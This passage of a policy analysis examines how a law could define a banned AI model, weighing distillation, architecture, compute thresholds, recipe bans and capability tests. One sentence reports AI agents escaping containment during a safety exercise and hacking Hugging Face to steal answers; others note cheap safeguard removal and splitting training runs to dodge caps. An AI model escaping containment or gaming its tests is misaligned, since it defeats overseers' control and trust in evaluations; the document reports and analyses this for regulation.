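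To prove this in court, a prosecutor would have to show that the accounts requesting the answers were linked to Moonshot, that the answers entered Moonshot's training data, and that Kimi K3 was trained on that data. The American developer's logs can help only with the first step, and the remaining evidence is mostly in China. Even the accounts may be hard to trace. Just Security reports Anthropic's earlier finding that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million of Claude's replies through over 24,000 accounts opened under false pretences. The agencies also describe proxy services, known as "transfer stations", and intermediaries that obscure who is asking.

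The agencies' account of DeepSeek shows how easily such a chain can break. They list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025, after that period ended and months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. But under a ban on models trained on Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs, the original R1 would be lawful and a later version might not be, so a court would need to know exactly which answers were used to train which release.

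The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This might make the answers less valuable, and distinctive alterations might even work as marks. But The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral, common practice, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry added that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to its scale, the evasion of access controls and the breach of companies' terms of use.

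That complaint is strongest where a company used false identities to get around a block, and weaker where it depends on the terms alone, because Henderson and Lemley doubt whether courts would enforce them. In November the chairmen of the two House committees investigating Chinese AI wrote that Beijing was using "stolen intelligence", but that description is hard to apply to text that nobody owns. One of the models on the agencies' list for Moonshot, gpt-oss-20b, is an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so distilling it may not have broken any rule.

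A ban on M would not need to resolve this dispute. A student trained with the permission of M's developer could be as dangerous as one trained through fraudulent accounts, and the statute should treat them alike. Legislators also cannot count on students becoming harmless as American companies get better at blocking distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Blocking access could stop a company from training a better student, but the students it has already released would keep working.

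## Defining a banned model by architecture, computing power or recipe

The models in cases 8 and 9 use neither M's weights nor its answers. One team followed M's published recipe, and the other had never heard of M. A ban can therefore cover these models only through what they can do or how their developers made them. A ban based on how a model is made has to name a design, an amount of computing power or a method.

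### Naming a design or a training method

The obvious design feature for a statute to name is attention, the central operation of the transformer architecture, which almost all large language models use. For each token, the model computes a query, and for every earlier token a key and a value. It multiplies the query by each key to set that earlier token's weight, then adds up the values using those weights. A statute might therefore ban any model that compares each token with every earlier one.

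Developers can avoid that wording by rearranging the arithmetic. In a variant called linear attention, the calculation for two earlier tokens is

(*q* × *k₁*) × *v₁* + (*q* × *k₂*) × *v₂* = *q* × (*k₁* × *v₁* + *k₂* × *v₂*).

If the query is 2, the keys are 1 and 2, and the values are 3 and 5, the left side is 6 + 20 and the right side is 2 × 13, so both equal 26. The left side compares the new token with each earlier one, while the right side uses a running total without returning to the individual tokens, as an older design called the recurrent network does. Ordinary attention includes another step that prevents this rearrangement, so it doesn't give the same answers as linear attention. But linear attention is a close enough substitute that MiniMax used it for most of the layers in MiniMax-01, one of its large models.

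A defendant could argue that the statute does not cover a model with a running total, and an American court might agree. In 2024 the Supreme Court read a mechanical definition just as literally when it held that a rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun.

Broader wording can instead cover too much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods, has drafted a treaty to prevent this. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) warns that banning only machine learning might push researchers towards other kinds of AI. It also concedes that the treaty's definition of AI may be too broad, because it could cover spellcheckers, which it should not.

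The more basic difficulty is that lawful and unlawful models often share an architecture. M has exactly the same design as L, so a ban on the design would cover L and every fine-tune of it. Even models of very different ability can have similar designs. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2 and is far more capable, but the two don't look that different as algorithms, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

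A ban could instead name a training method. Reasoning models are the best example of how much a method can matter. Their developers use reinforcement learning to train them to work through a problem before answering, and on some benchmarks this was as big an improvement as the transformer, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. If M's developer had used reinforcement learning on long tasks, a legislator might ban that method. Another developer could then have a model attempt each task many times, keep the successful attempts and fine-tune the model on them as ordinary examples. Success would still determine what the model learns, but the ban might not apply because the final step is supervised learning.

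A model's architecture is easier to check than its training method, but it indicates less about how dangerous the model is. The settings file that comes with a model's weights usually names the architecture, so a holder can find it in seconds. The file does not have to mention the training method, and an enforcer would probably need the developer's scripts or logs to prove which method was used.

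Scher and colleagues try to prevent substitution by listing what is allowed. Under their draft, training runs above a certain size could use only approved architectures, data preparation methods and training algorithms. This would stop developers from replacing a banned technique with a newly invented one, but it would also make every new technique unlawful in those runs until an official approved it. The list would do little about case 8 if M's developer had used ordinary techniques already on it.

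### Training compute as the test

Compute thresholds do not depend on a model's design. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications, as it does in the New York law that copied this definition. However, a person counts as a "frontier developer" only if they use, or intend to use, that much computing themselves. Someone who lightly fine-tunes a very large model would probably have a frontier model without being a frontier developer. That works for a law about developers' duties, but a ban on possession would have to apply to the model regardless of who trained it.

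The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10^25 floating-point operations, and the European Commission can change it as algorithms and hardware improve.

The US Commerce Department used a threshold of 10^26 training operations in an export rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration said in May that it would rescind. The rule required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models but exempted weights that anyone could download. It could still cover a model that a company built from an open one and kept private, if the further training was extensive enough. A ban on M could not copy the exemption, because M's weights are public.

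At 1.2 × 10^25 operations, M is below the American thresholds by a factor of about eight. The European threshold separates M from L only because L is exactly at 10^25, so any further training puts it above the threshold. A ban based on cumulative compute would therefore prohibit every otherwise lawful fine-tune of L, including a customer-service assistant, while leaving L legal.

A threshold of 1.1 × 10^25 operations would exempt small fine-tunes of L and still cover M and case 8. It would also cover anyone who used more than 10^24 operations to train L further for a harmless purpose, such as teaching it new languages, but it would miss the small student in case 6. Whether it covered case 9 would depend on how efficiently the developer worked.

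Someone who downloads a model cannot work out how much computing power its training used unless the developer has published the total. They can tell from the file's size how many weights the model contains, but not how many tokens it was trained on. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes whether it was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which requires 4.2 × 10^23 operations, or on 24 trillion, which requires 10^25.

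A ban is easier to enforce while a model is being trained than afterwards. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Inspectors can find a large data centre, check its records and estimate the number of operations from its chips and running time. Once the developer releases the weights, this evidence does not show who holds a copy.

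### Getting the same ability with less training

Some techniques, such as distillation, let a developer match a large model while staying under the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe another technique, model expansion, in which the developer places a small trained model's weights inside a larger network, adds new weights to fill the rest and trains the result. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained.

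The reported savings ranged from 20% to 76%, with the highest on an image-recognition model. The same method saved about 60% on a GPT-style language model and 39% on BERT, an older language model. In a separate comparison, expanded models needed about half the computing to match models trained from scratch, and training the original small model took only 1% of the total.

Even the smallest saving, 20%, would reduce M's 1.2 × 10^25 operations to 9.6 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. A 76% saving would reduce them to 2.9 × 10^24.

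Counting cumulative compute prevents evasion when the original training and the expansion are each below the threshold but together exceed it. It doesn't help when the total is also below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the threshold for expanded models. A threshold of 10^26 would become 5 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest savings in compute. But a prosecutor would then have to prove that the developer had used expansion, so the definition would again depend on a method that may leave no obvious sign in the finished weights.

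A developer can also use more computing when the model runs. One way is to let the model attempt a task many times and keep the best answer. If it succeeds on 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

Making many attempts at a problem is useful only if someone can recognise the successful one, which is easier in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computing power per request can replace about 100 times more training compute. In mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

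They suggest adding the equivalent training compute to a model's total. A model trained with 10^24 operations would count as a 10^26 model if its developer used 1,000 times the normal amount of computing per request. This could work for a company that runs its own service, but it is a poor way to define a file, because whether the same weights were legal would depend on how many GPUs the user had.

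Pistillo and Villalobos note that developers may find this route uneconomic because it makes every request more expensive. That might discourage a business with millions of customers, but it would do much less to discourage a criminal who needs only one successful attack.

### How a fixed threshold loses coverage

Training methods and data also improve for everyone, so each year a developer needs less computing to reach a given level of ability. If M's level takes *C* operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it takes

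*C* ÷ *rᵗ*.

The most recent estimate of *r* is also one of the lowest. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combines one estimate for running models with three for training them and gets 0.92 log points a year, which is a factor of *e*^0.92, or about 2.5. His range is 1.5 to 7.5.

Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on an index of general ability, it fits a line through the models that set a new low for the training compute used to reach that level. The median result is that the compute needed falls 16-fold each year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold.

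The table starts from M's 1.2 × 10^25 operations and shows when the requirement would fall below three possible thresholds.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Below 10^25 | Below 10^24 | Below 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.4 months | 2.7 years | 7.7 years |
| 10-fold | 4 weeks | 13 months | 3.1 years |
| 60-fold | 16 days | 7 months | 1.7 years |

A threshold just below M therefore stops working within three months even at the slowest of these rates. A threshold of 10^24 lasts longer, but it also covers L and many other lawful models from the start. Performing 10^22 operations would cost at most about $56,000, which a small business could afford.

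These figures are rough because the evidence is limited. Epoch AI says many developers don't disclose how much computing they use, and some of the trend lines in these studies are based on only a handful of models. One trend line implied an implausible 30,000-fold improvement in a year. Results also depend on how researchers judge two models equally capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale and found faster rates than earlier work, though broadly consistent with it.

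The headline rates may also overstate how much small developers gain. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023 may have come from replacing an older recurrent design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and from a better balance between model size and training data. The benefit of the transformer grows with scale. In the paper's experiments, as Epoch AI reports them, it cut the computing needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16.

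If most progress worked like this, someone training a model far below the threshold would gain less than the yearly rate suggests, and the last column of the table would be too pessimistic. But the study extrapolates from experiments of at most 10^18 operations to runs of 10^23. Epoch AI also thinks much recent progress comes from better training data, which can help small developers too.

If a legislator lowered the threshold every year to keep up with the 2.5-fold rate, it would fall from 10^25 to 4 × 10^24 after one year. This would make L illegal, although L had not changed and was no more dangerous than before. L's developer used older methods, so L needed more computing power to reach a lower level of ability.

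The threshold should therefore be lower for models trained later. L would keep the threshold that applied when its developer trained it. An enforcer would then have to prove the training date, and a developer could pass off a new model as an old one unless someone had a dated copy or hash of it.

Choosing the wrong rate would also cause large errors. If the statute assumed a 2.5-fold yearly fall but the real rate was tenfold, the threshold after two years would be 1.6 × 10^24. A model like M would take only 1.2 × 10^23, so the ban would miss it. If the statute assumed a tenfold fall but the real rate was 2.5-fold, the threshold would be 10^23, about a nineteenth of what a model like M required. The ban would then cover many models far less capable than M.

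A fixed compute threshold misses more dangerous models over time, because better methods let developers train them with less compute. It also covers more ordinary models as developers use more compute for training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year and that the very largest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations.

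### Banning the recipe

A narrow ban could cover any model whose developer followed M's recipe, including case 8, which none of the definitions based on M's weights or outputs covered. But a recipe involves hundreds of choices about data, settings and the order of training. If the second team replaced one dataset and shortened one stage, a court would have to decide whether it had still followed M's recipe. The statute could cover recipes that are "substantially the same", but experts would then argue over which steps gave M its ability. Comparing the models' weights could not settle the question, and the best evidence would be the team's own scripts and logs.

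MIRI's draft treaty has a much wider scope. It limits large-scale training in general, whichever recipe the developer uses, together with research that would make smaller training runs more powerful. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce three limits:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody could use more than 10^23 operations for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
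- Any run above 10^22 operations would need advance approval.

Anyone who wanted to exceed 10^22 operations would have to submit the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. To make secret training difficult, governments would move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored facilities. A group kept elsewhere could have at most the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that a group of that size would take around a week to perform 10^22 operations.

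Turning L into M took 2 × 10^24 operations, 20 times the cap on post-training, so the draft would stop the team in case 8. The hospital's medical fine-tune used exactly 10^23 operations, just within the cap, but the hospital would need signatures from both countries' inspectors. The draft allows exceptions for medical technology and other uses that officials consider safe.

The definitions don't expressly require adding successive runs together. Someone could try to split M's training into 200 runs of 10^22 operations, none of which would need approval. One permitted group of chips would take nearly four years to complete them, but 50 groups working in parallel might finish in a month, if their owners found a way to combine the results. A law based on these caps should count all the training a model has received since the law took effect, whoever did it.

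Scher and colleagues would leave existing models in use. They estimate that by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had taken more than 10^24 operations to train, and they consider it infeasible to stop people from using them because many have public weights. If M came out before the agreement took effect, people could keep their copies, and the draft would prevent only large modifications.

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, explains why the institute wants to act before a dangerous model exists. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Controlling a dangerous model once it exists would mean monitoring even small groups of chips that could run it, and a legislator who bans M after its release would face the same task.

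The table compares the draft with a ban on M's architecture and a ban on models that took more than 10^25 operations in total. It assumes that L, M and the base model in case 6 existed before the agreement.

| Case | M's architecture | More than 10^25 operations | Would MIRI's draft prevent someone from making it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact copy | Covered | Covered | No |
| 2. 4-bit copy | Covered | Covered | No |
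| 3. Medical fine-tune | Covered | Covered | Only if inspectors refuse |
| 4. Merged model | Covered | Covered if its parents' training counts | No |
| 5. Adapter alone | Not covered | Not covered | Only above 10^23, or if inspectors refuse |
| 6. Student of M | Depends on its design | Not covered | No |
| 7. Trained on a web crawl | Depends on its design | Depends on its size | Yes, above 10^24 |
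| 8. M's recipe applied to L | Covered | Covered | Yes |
| 9. Unrelated equivalent | Not covered | Depends on efficiency | Yes, above 10^24 |

The draft is strongest on cases 8 and 9. It is weakest on copies, merges and models distilled with little computing power, because making them takes little or no training.

### Limits on research

The caps would lose their effect as training became more efficient, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover work that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose models or greatly reduce the computing they need, methods of training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Officials would classify each restricted activity as controlled, meaning they would monitor it, or banned. Governments would have to prohibit funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, would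 remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They justify the restriction with an older estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and with the risk of sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer alone cut the requirement by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years' progress at that rate. They think enforcement is possible because relatively few people do this work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the group that matters most numbers in the hundreds. Officials could interview these researchers, keep track of where they work and reward whistleblowers.

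Many more people might need watching. The same authors estimate that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and that millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. This concern is growing because AI already does part of the research at leading companies.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but they use compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the coalition's technical body could still test new models under the draft and use the results to update the thresholds. A compute limit chosen this way depends on a judgement about which abilities are dangerous.

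### How quickly others catch up

The value of banning a recipe depends on how much other developers need it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

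AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, but got only as far in the network attack as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the network attack than a weaker Anthropic model released seven months earlier.

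The longer test is closer to the ability the law banned M for, but AISI has fewer tests of this kind and so treats it as weaker evidence. AISI also cautions that the results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. At least one open model, the Zhipu model in the House committees' November report, seems to have come close to Mythos Preview.

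General ability shows a similar lag but a different trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the average gap at four months since January 2026 and finds it has widened slightly since October 2025. Both results can be true because AISI tested only cyber skills and compared different periods. Epoch AI also estimates that one gaming GPU costing under $2,500 can run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, although developers may have tuned some of these small models to the benchmarks.

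These lags don't show whether the followers caught up through published methods, distillation, their own research or a mixture. DeepSeek seemed to match OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, even though OpenAI had not published its recipe. If that is typical, suppressing M's recipe would delay equivalents only a little. The delay would be even shorter because M's weights and recipe are already public, so a follower can start at once.

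If a ban covers only M and its descendants, an equivalent model outside the ban might therefore appear within half a year. The ban could still be worthwhile if defenders used that time to fix the weaknesses that M could exploit. AISI describes the gap as a short period in which to prepare.

### Whether a recipe is speech

A recipe is text and code, and publishing either is normally protected speech in the United States. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it.

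Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish his encryption program. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code could be expression. It struck down the government's licensing rules for such programs as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they could. The withdrawn opinion is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the rules were valid.

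M's recipe has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than its weights. Researchers read papers about training methods to learn from them, but nobody reads a model's 70 billion weights. The panel in *Bernstein* stressed that it was considering source code, which people can read, and did not hold that all software is expressive.

Courts have also allowed the government to restrict code because of what it does. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), officials had let Philip Karn export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. The trial judge upheld the decision because the government was concerned about how the software would be used abroad, not about the ideas in it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it.

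On this reasoning, a court might allow restrictions on M's training scripts, which a computer can run directly, but not on the paper that explains them. Restricting only the scripts would achieve little, because a team that can spend several million dollars on computing can probably write its own from a good paper, and AI coding tools make this easier.

A government could also argue that national security justifies restricting the paper. Scher and colleagues cite the "born secret" rule in American atomic energy law, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. Courts have not settled whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 a trial judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.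 A case over the recipe for M could end the same way, since an order against one website would not remove copies from others.

The safer approach is to ban training a model with the recipe but allow publishing the recipe. Federal explosives law draws a similar line between speech and conduct. Teaching someone to make a bomb is a crime if the teacher intends the lesson to help with a violent federal crime or knows that the student plans one, but publishing instructions for the general public is not enough by itself. Under a comparable rule, the team in case 8 would break the law by training its model, but the researchers who described M's recipe would not, unless they meant to help someone break the ban.

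Even this rule has to describe the banned recipe, and a description precise enough to give developers fair warning would be detailed enough to follow. That does no further harm in M's case, because its recipe is already public. But if the banned model's developer had kept its methods secret, the government would have to either publish them or describe them so vaguely that other developers could not tell whether they were breaking the law.

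## Defining a banned model by measured capability

A ban can describe what M can do instead of how developers made it. Suppose the statute covers any model that completes more than 50% of a set of long tasks without human help. The team that followed M's recipe (case 8) and the team that never heard of M (case 9) would then both have a banned model, as would anyone with an exact copy. The small student in case 6 would also be banned if it had learned the ability from M's answers. The hospital could keep its medical tool, which no longer has the ability. Prosecutors would have to prove a model's score instead of tracing where its weights came from, but the score depends on much more than the weights.

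### Capability in recent bills and orders

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would prohibit building or deploying artificial superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from earlier that month, defines the term as a system that equals or outperforms people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

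The introduced bill seems to set a higher bar. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, and does not mention easy modification. Scher and colleagues use "superintelligence" more narrowly still, for AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

These differences would matter in court. Suppose a tester compares a model with people in 20 domains, and the model does better in 8, equally well in 5 and worse in 7. It matches or exceeds people in 13 domains, which is arguably a broad range, but it beats them in only 8, which is not most of the 20. The result also depends on whether "human" means an average adult or a specialist, and on whether the tester counts tasks or domains. If 700 of 1,000 tasks are programming problems, a model that excels only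 at programming beats people at most tasks but in only one domain.

Nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity, so an enforcer would need indirect signs. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. If a precursor led to a ban rather than only to monitoring, the ban could cover an ordinary chatbot that can bluff in a card game, because it has some capacity to deceive humans.

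M is good at long tasks, but nothing in the example shows that it is better than people in most domains. The bill would affect M mainly through a separate pause on developing systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That pause would also apply to L, whose training took exactly 10^25 operations.

ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would also ban superintelligence and restrict its precursors. ControlAI, a campaign group, found a Labour MP to introduce it as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

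President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals only with cyber capabilities. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of these capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The designation does not prohibit anything. Developers can volunteer a model for assessment and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it directs officials to help operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get covered models for cyber defence where appropriate.

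Ten days later, well before the deadline for the benchmark, Lutnick restricted Mythos and Fable by name. Running the benchmark on other companies' models could have answered Congress's question about whether those models were equally capable.

*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the review exempts open-weight models from American companies, and that in August the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The exemption gives up the main advantage of a capability rule, equal treatment for equally capable models. If M's developer were American, M would escape the review, even though nobody can recall its weights after release.

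The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says a July House bill on emergency shutdowns would let the Homeland Security secretary order the shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. Such incidents include a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. An incident is easier to prove than a capability, but a legislator who wants to prevent the first disaster needs a test that applies before it happens.

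The bill would not cover M. It applies to systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at prevailing cloud prices, while M's computing cost between $14 million and $67 million, including L's training. It also covers only operators that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, so an order could not apply to a person running downloaded weights at home. Whether a system meets the price threshold can change with chip rents. At the rents SemiAnalysis reported, computing worth $80 million in October 2025 would have cost about $111 million in March 2026. Homeland Security would have to consider capabilities when it revised the definitions each year, but the bill sets no capability test.

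### What the statute has to say about the test

A legislator who wanted to ban M's ability could write a test in which an agency gives the model 100 tasks, each of which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. The model can use a command line and a web browser, and it has one attempt and $50 of computing for each task. It exceeds the limit if it completes more than 50 tasks. Changing any of these terms can change the result even if the model's weights stay the same.

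A model's measured capability can depend heavily on the effort allowed in the test. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, has three settings for how long it reasons, which the user selects with a line of text. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, OpenAI measured scores of 47.9%, 52.6% and 62.4% on the low, medium and high settings. If the law banned models that scored above 50%, the same file would be lawful on the low setting and illegal on the other two. Apertus 1.5 also scores higher with its thinking mode on. Tools had a similar effect on gpt-oss-120b, raising its score on the low setting from 50.4% to 72.9% on the 2025 problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition.

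The number of attempts can move the limit even further. If every task is equally hard and attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 13% of the time will solve a task at least once in five attempts with probability

1 − 0.87^5 ≈ 50%.

A statute could ban any model that completes "50% of tasks in five attempts", but that wording fits two different rules. If one success in five attempts is enough to complete a task, the ban covers models that succeed on about 13% of attempts or more. If all five attempts must succeed, a model has to succeed about 87% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute allowed five attempts at each of its short cyber tasks, and a statute that used its scores would also have to adopt its scoring rule.

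Developers also improve scores by choosing among attempts. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each. It solved 80.2% when it made several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke existing software tests and used a scoring model to pick the best of the rest. A tester who allowed only one attempt would have underestimated by 7.5 points the score that a criminal could have reached with the same method.

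Safeguards create the opposite problem. A model that could solve 60% of hacking tasks but refuses half of them will score about 30%. That score is misleading if the holder can remove the safeguards, and removing them cost only $4,400 for the Zhipu model that the House committees described in November. The statute therefore has to let the tester fine-tune a model before testing it, but limit how much. Without a limit, the agency could train the ability into a harmless model and then declare it illegal.

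An agency or an independent laboratory should run the test, since a developer who wants to stay below the limit has an incentive to choose a weak set-up. The tester also has to monitor how the model gets its answers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. A score obtained by stealing answers is weak evidence of how well a model can do the assigned tasks, although the theft itself may be a stronger reason to worry about the model.

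### How many tasks are enough

Even with a fixed set-up, a score is an estimate. If the tester draws *n* independent tasks at random from a large pool, and the model would succeed on a share *p* of the whole pool, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

For *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 100, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.05, or 9.8 percentage points either way. Reducing it to two points takes (1.96 ÷ 0.02)² × 0.25, or about 2,400 tasks. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

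A prosecutor would have to prove that a model's true success rate is above the limit, which is harder than estimating the rate. If the limit is 50%, a score of 51% on 100 tasks is weak evidence that the model exceeds it. The table shows the lowest score that a model exactly at the limit would reach no more than 5% of the time.

| Tasks | Margin at 50% | Score needed to show that a model exceeds the limit | Computing at $50 a task |
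|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 59% | $5,000 |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 54.3% | $20,000 |
| 2,400 | 2.0 points | 51.7% | $120,000 |

On 100 tasks, a model with a true rate of 55% would reach 59% only about a quarter of the time, so the test would miss about three in four such models. A test with 2,400 tasks would detect nearly all of them. A court could reasonably consider a 5% risk of error too high for a prison sentence. Reducing that risk below 1% would require a score of 63% on the 100-task test, which would then miss even more models above the limit.

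If the statute simply banned every model that scored above 50 on 100 tasks, it could ban models whose true success rate is below 50%. A model with a true rate of 45% would score above 50 about 13% of the time because of an unlucky choice of tasks, and its holder could not detect this by inspecting the model file.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If 100 tasks come from 20 scenarios, with five closely related tasks in each, and a model solves either all five tasks in a scenario or none of them, the tester has only 20 independent results and the margin is about 22 points.

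Running the same tasks repeatedly is a cheaper way to gather data, but it may reduce the margin of error only a little. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Running each of 100 tasks ten times instead of once reduces the margin only from 9.8 points to 8.1, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks the tester chose. If the statute instead names those 100 tasks and bans models by their average score on them, the choice of tasks no longer adds uncertainty, and the margin is 5.9 points with one run of each task and 1.9 with ten. A fixed list therefore makes the score much easier to prove, but the score then describes performance on that list and not on long tasks in general.

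Capability is harder to measure on long tasks, because they are expensive to write and few exist. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the law had set a limit of eight hours, this result could not have shown whether the model exceeded it.

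### When a model is easily modified

A ban based only on a test score would be easy to escape, because someone could suppress M's ability for the test and restore it afterwards. The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" in Sanders and Casar's summary covers that case, but "easily" is undefined. A court would need to know how much money and time the modification may take, and what the person doing it may use.

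The table prices four changes, using the same rates as before. The times assume 100 GPUs.

| Change | Computing cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a suppressed ability with 10^22 operations | $12,000 to $56,000 | 3 to 8 days |
| Applying M's recipe to L | $2.4 million to $11 million | 2 to 4 years |
| Training L on a million of M's answers | $500 to $2,400 | 3 to 8 hours |
| Replacing L's weights with M's | Storage and transfer | Minutes |

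Suppose the statute defines "easily" as costing at most $100,000 and taking at most 30 days. M with its ability suppressed would remain illegal if 10^22 operations could restore the ability. L would remain lawful even after M's developer published the recipe, because following it costs at least 24 times the limit. A richer team could use 1,000 GPUs and finish in two to five months, but the cost would be the same.

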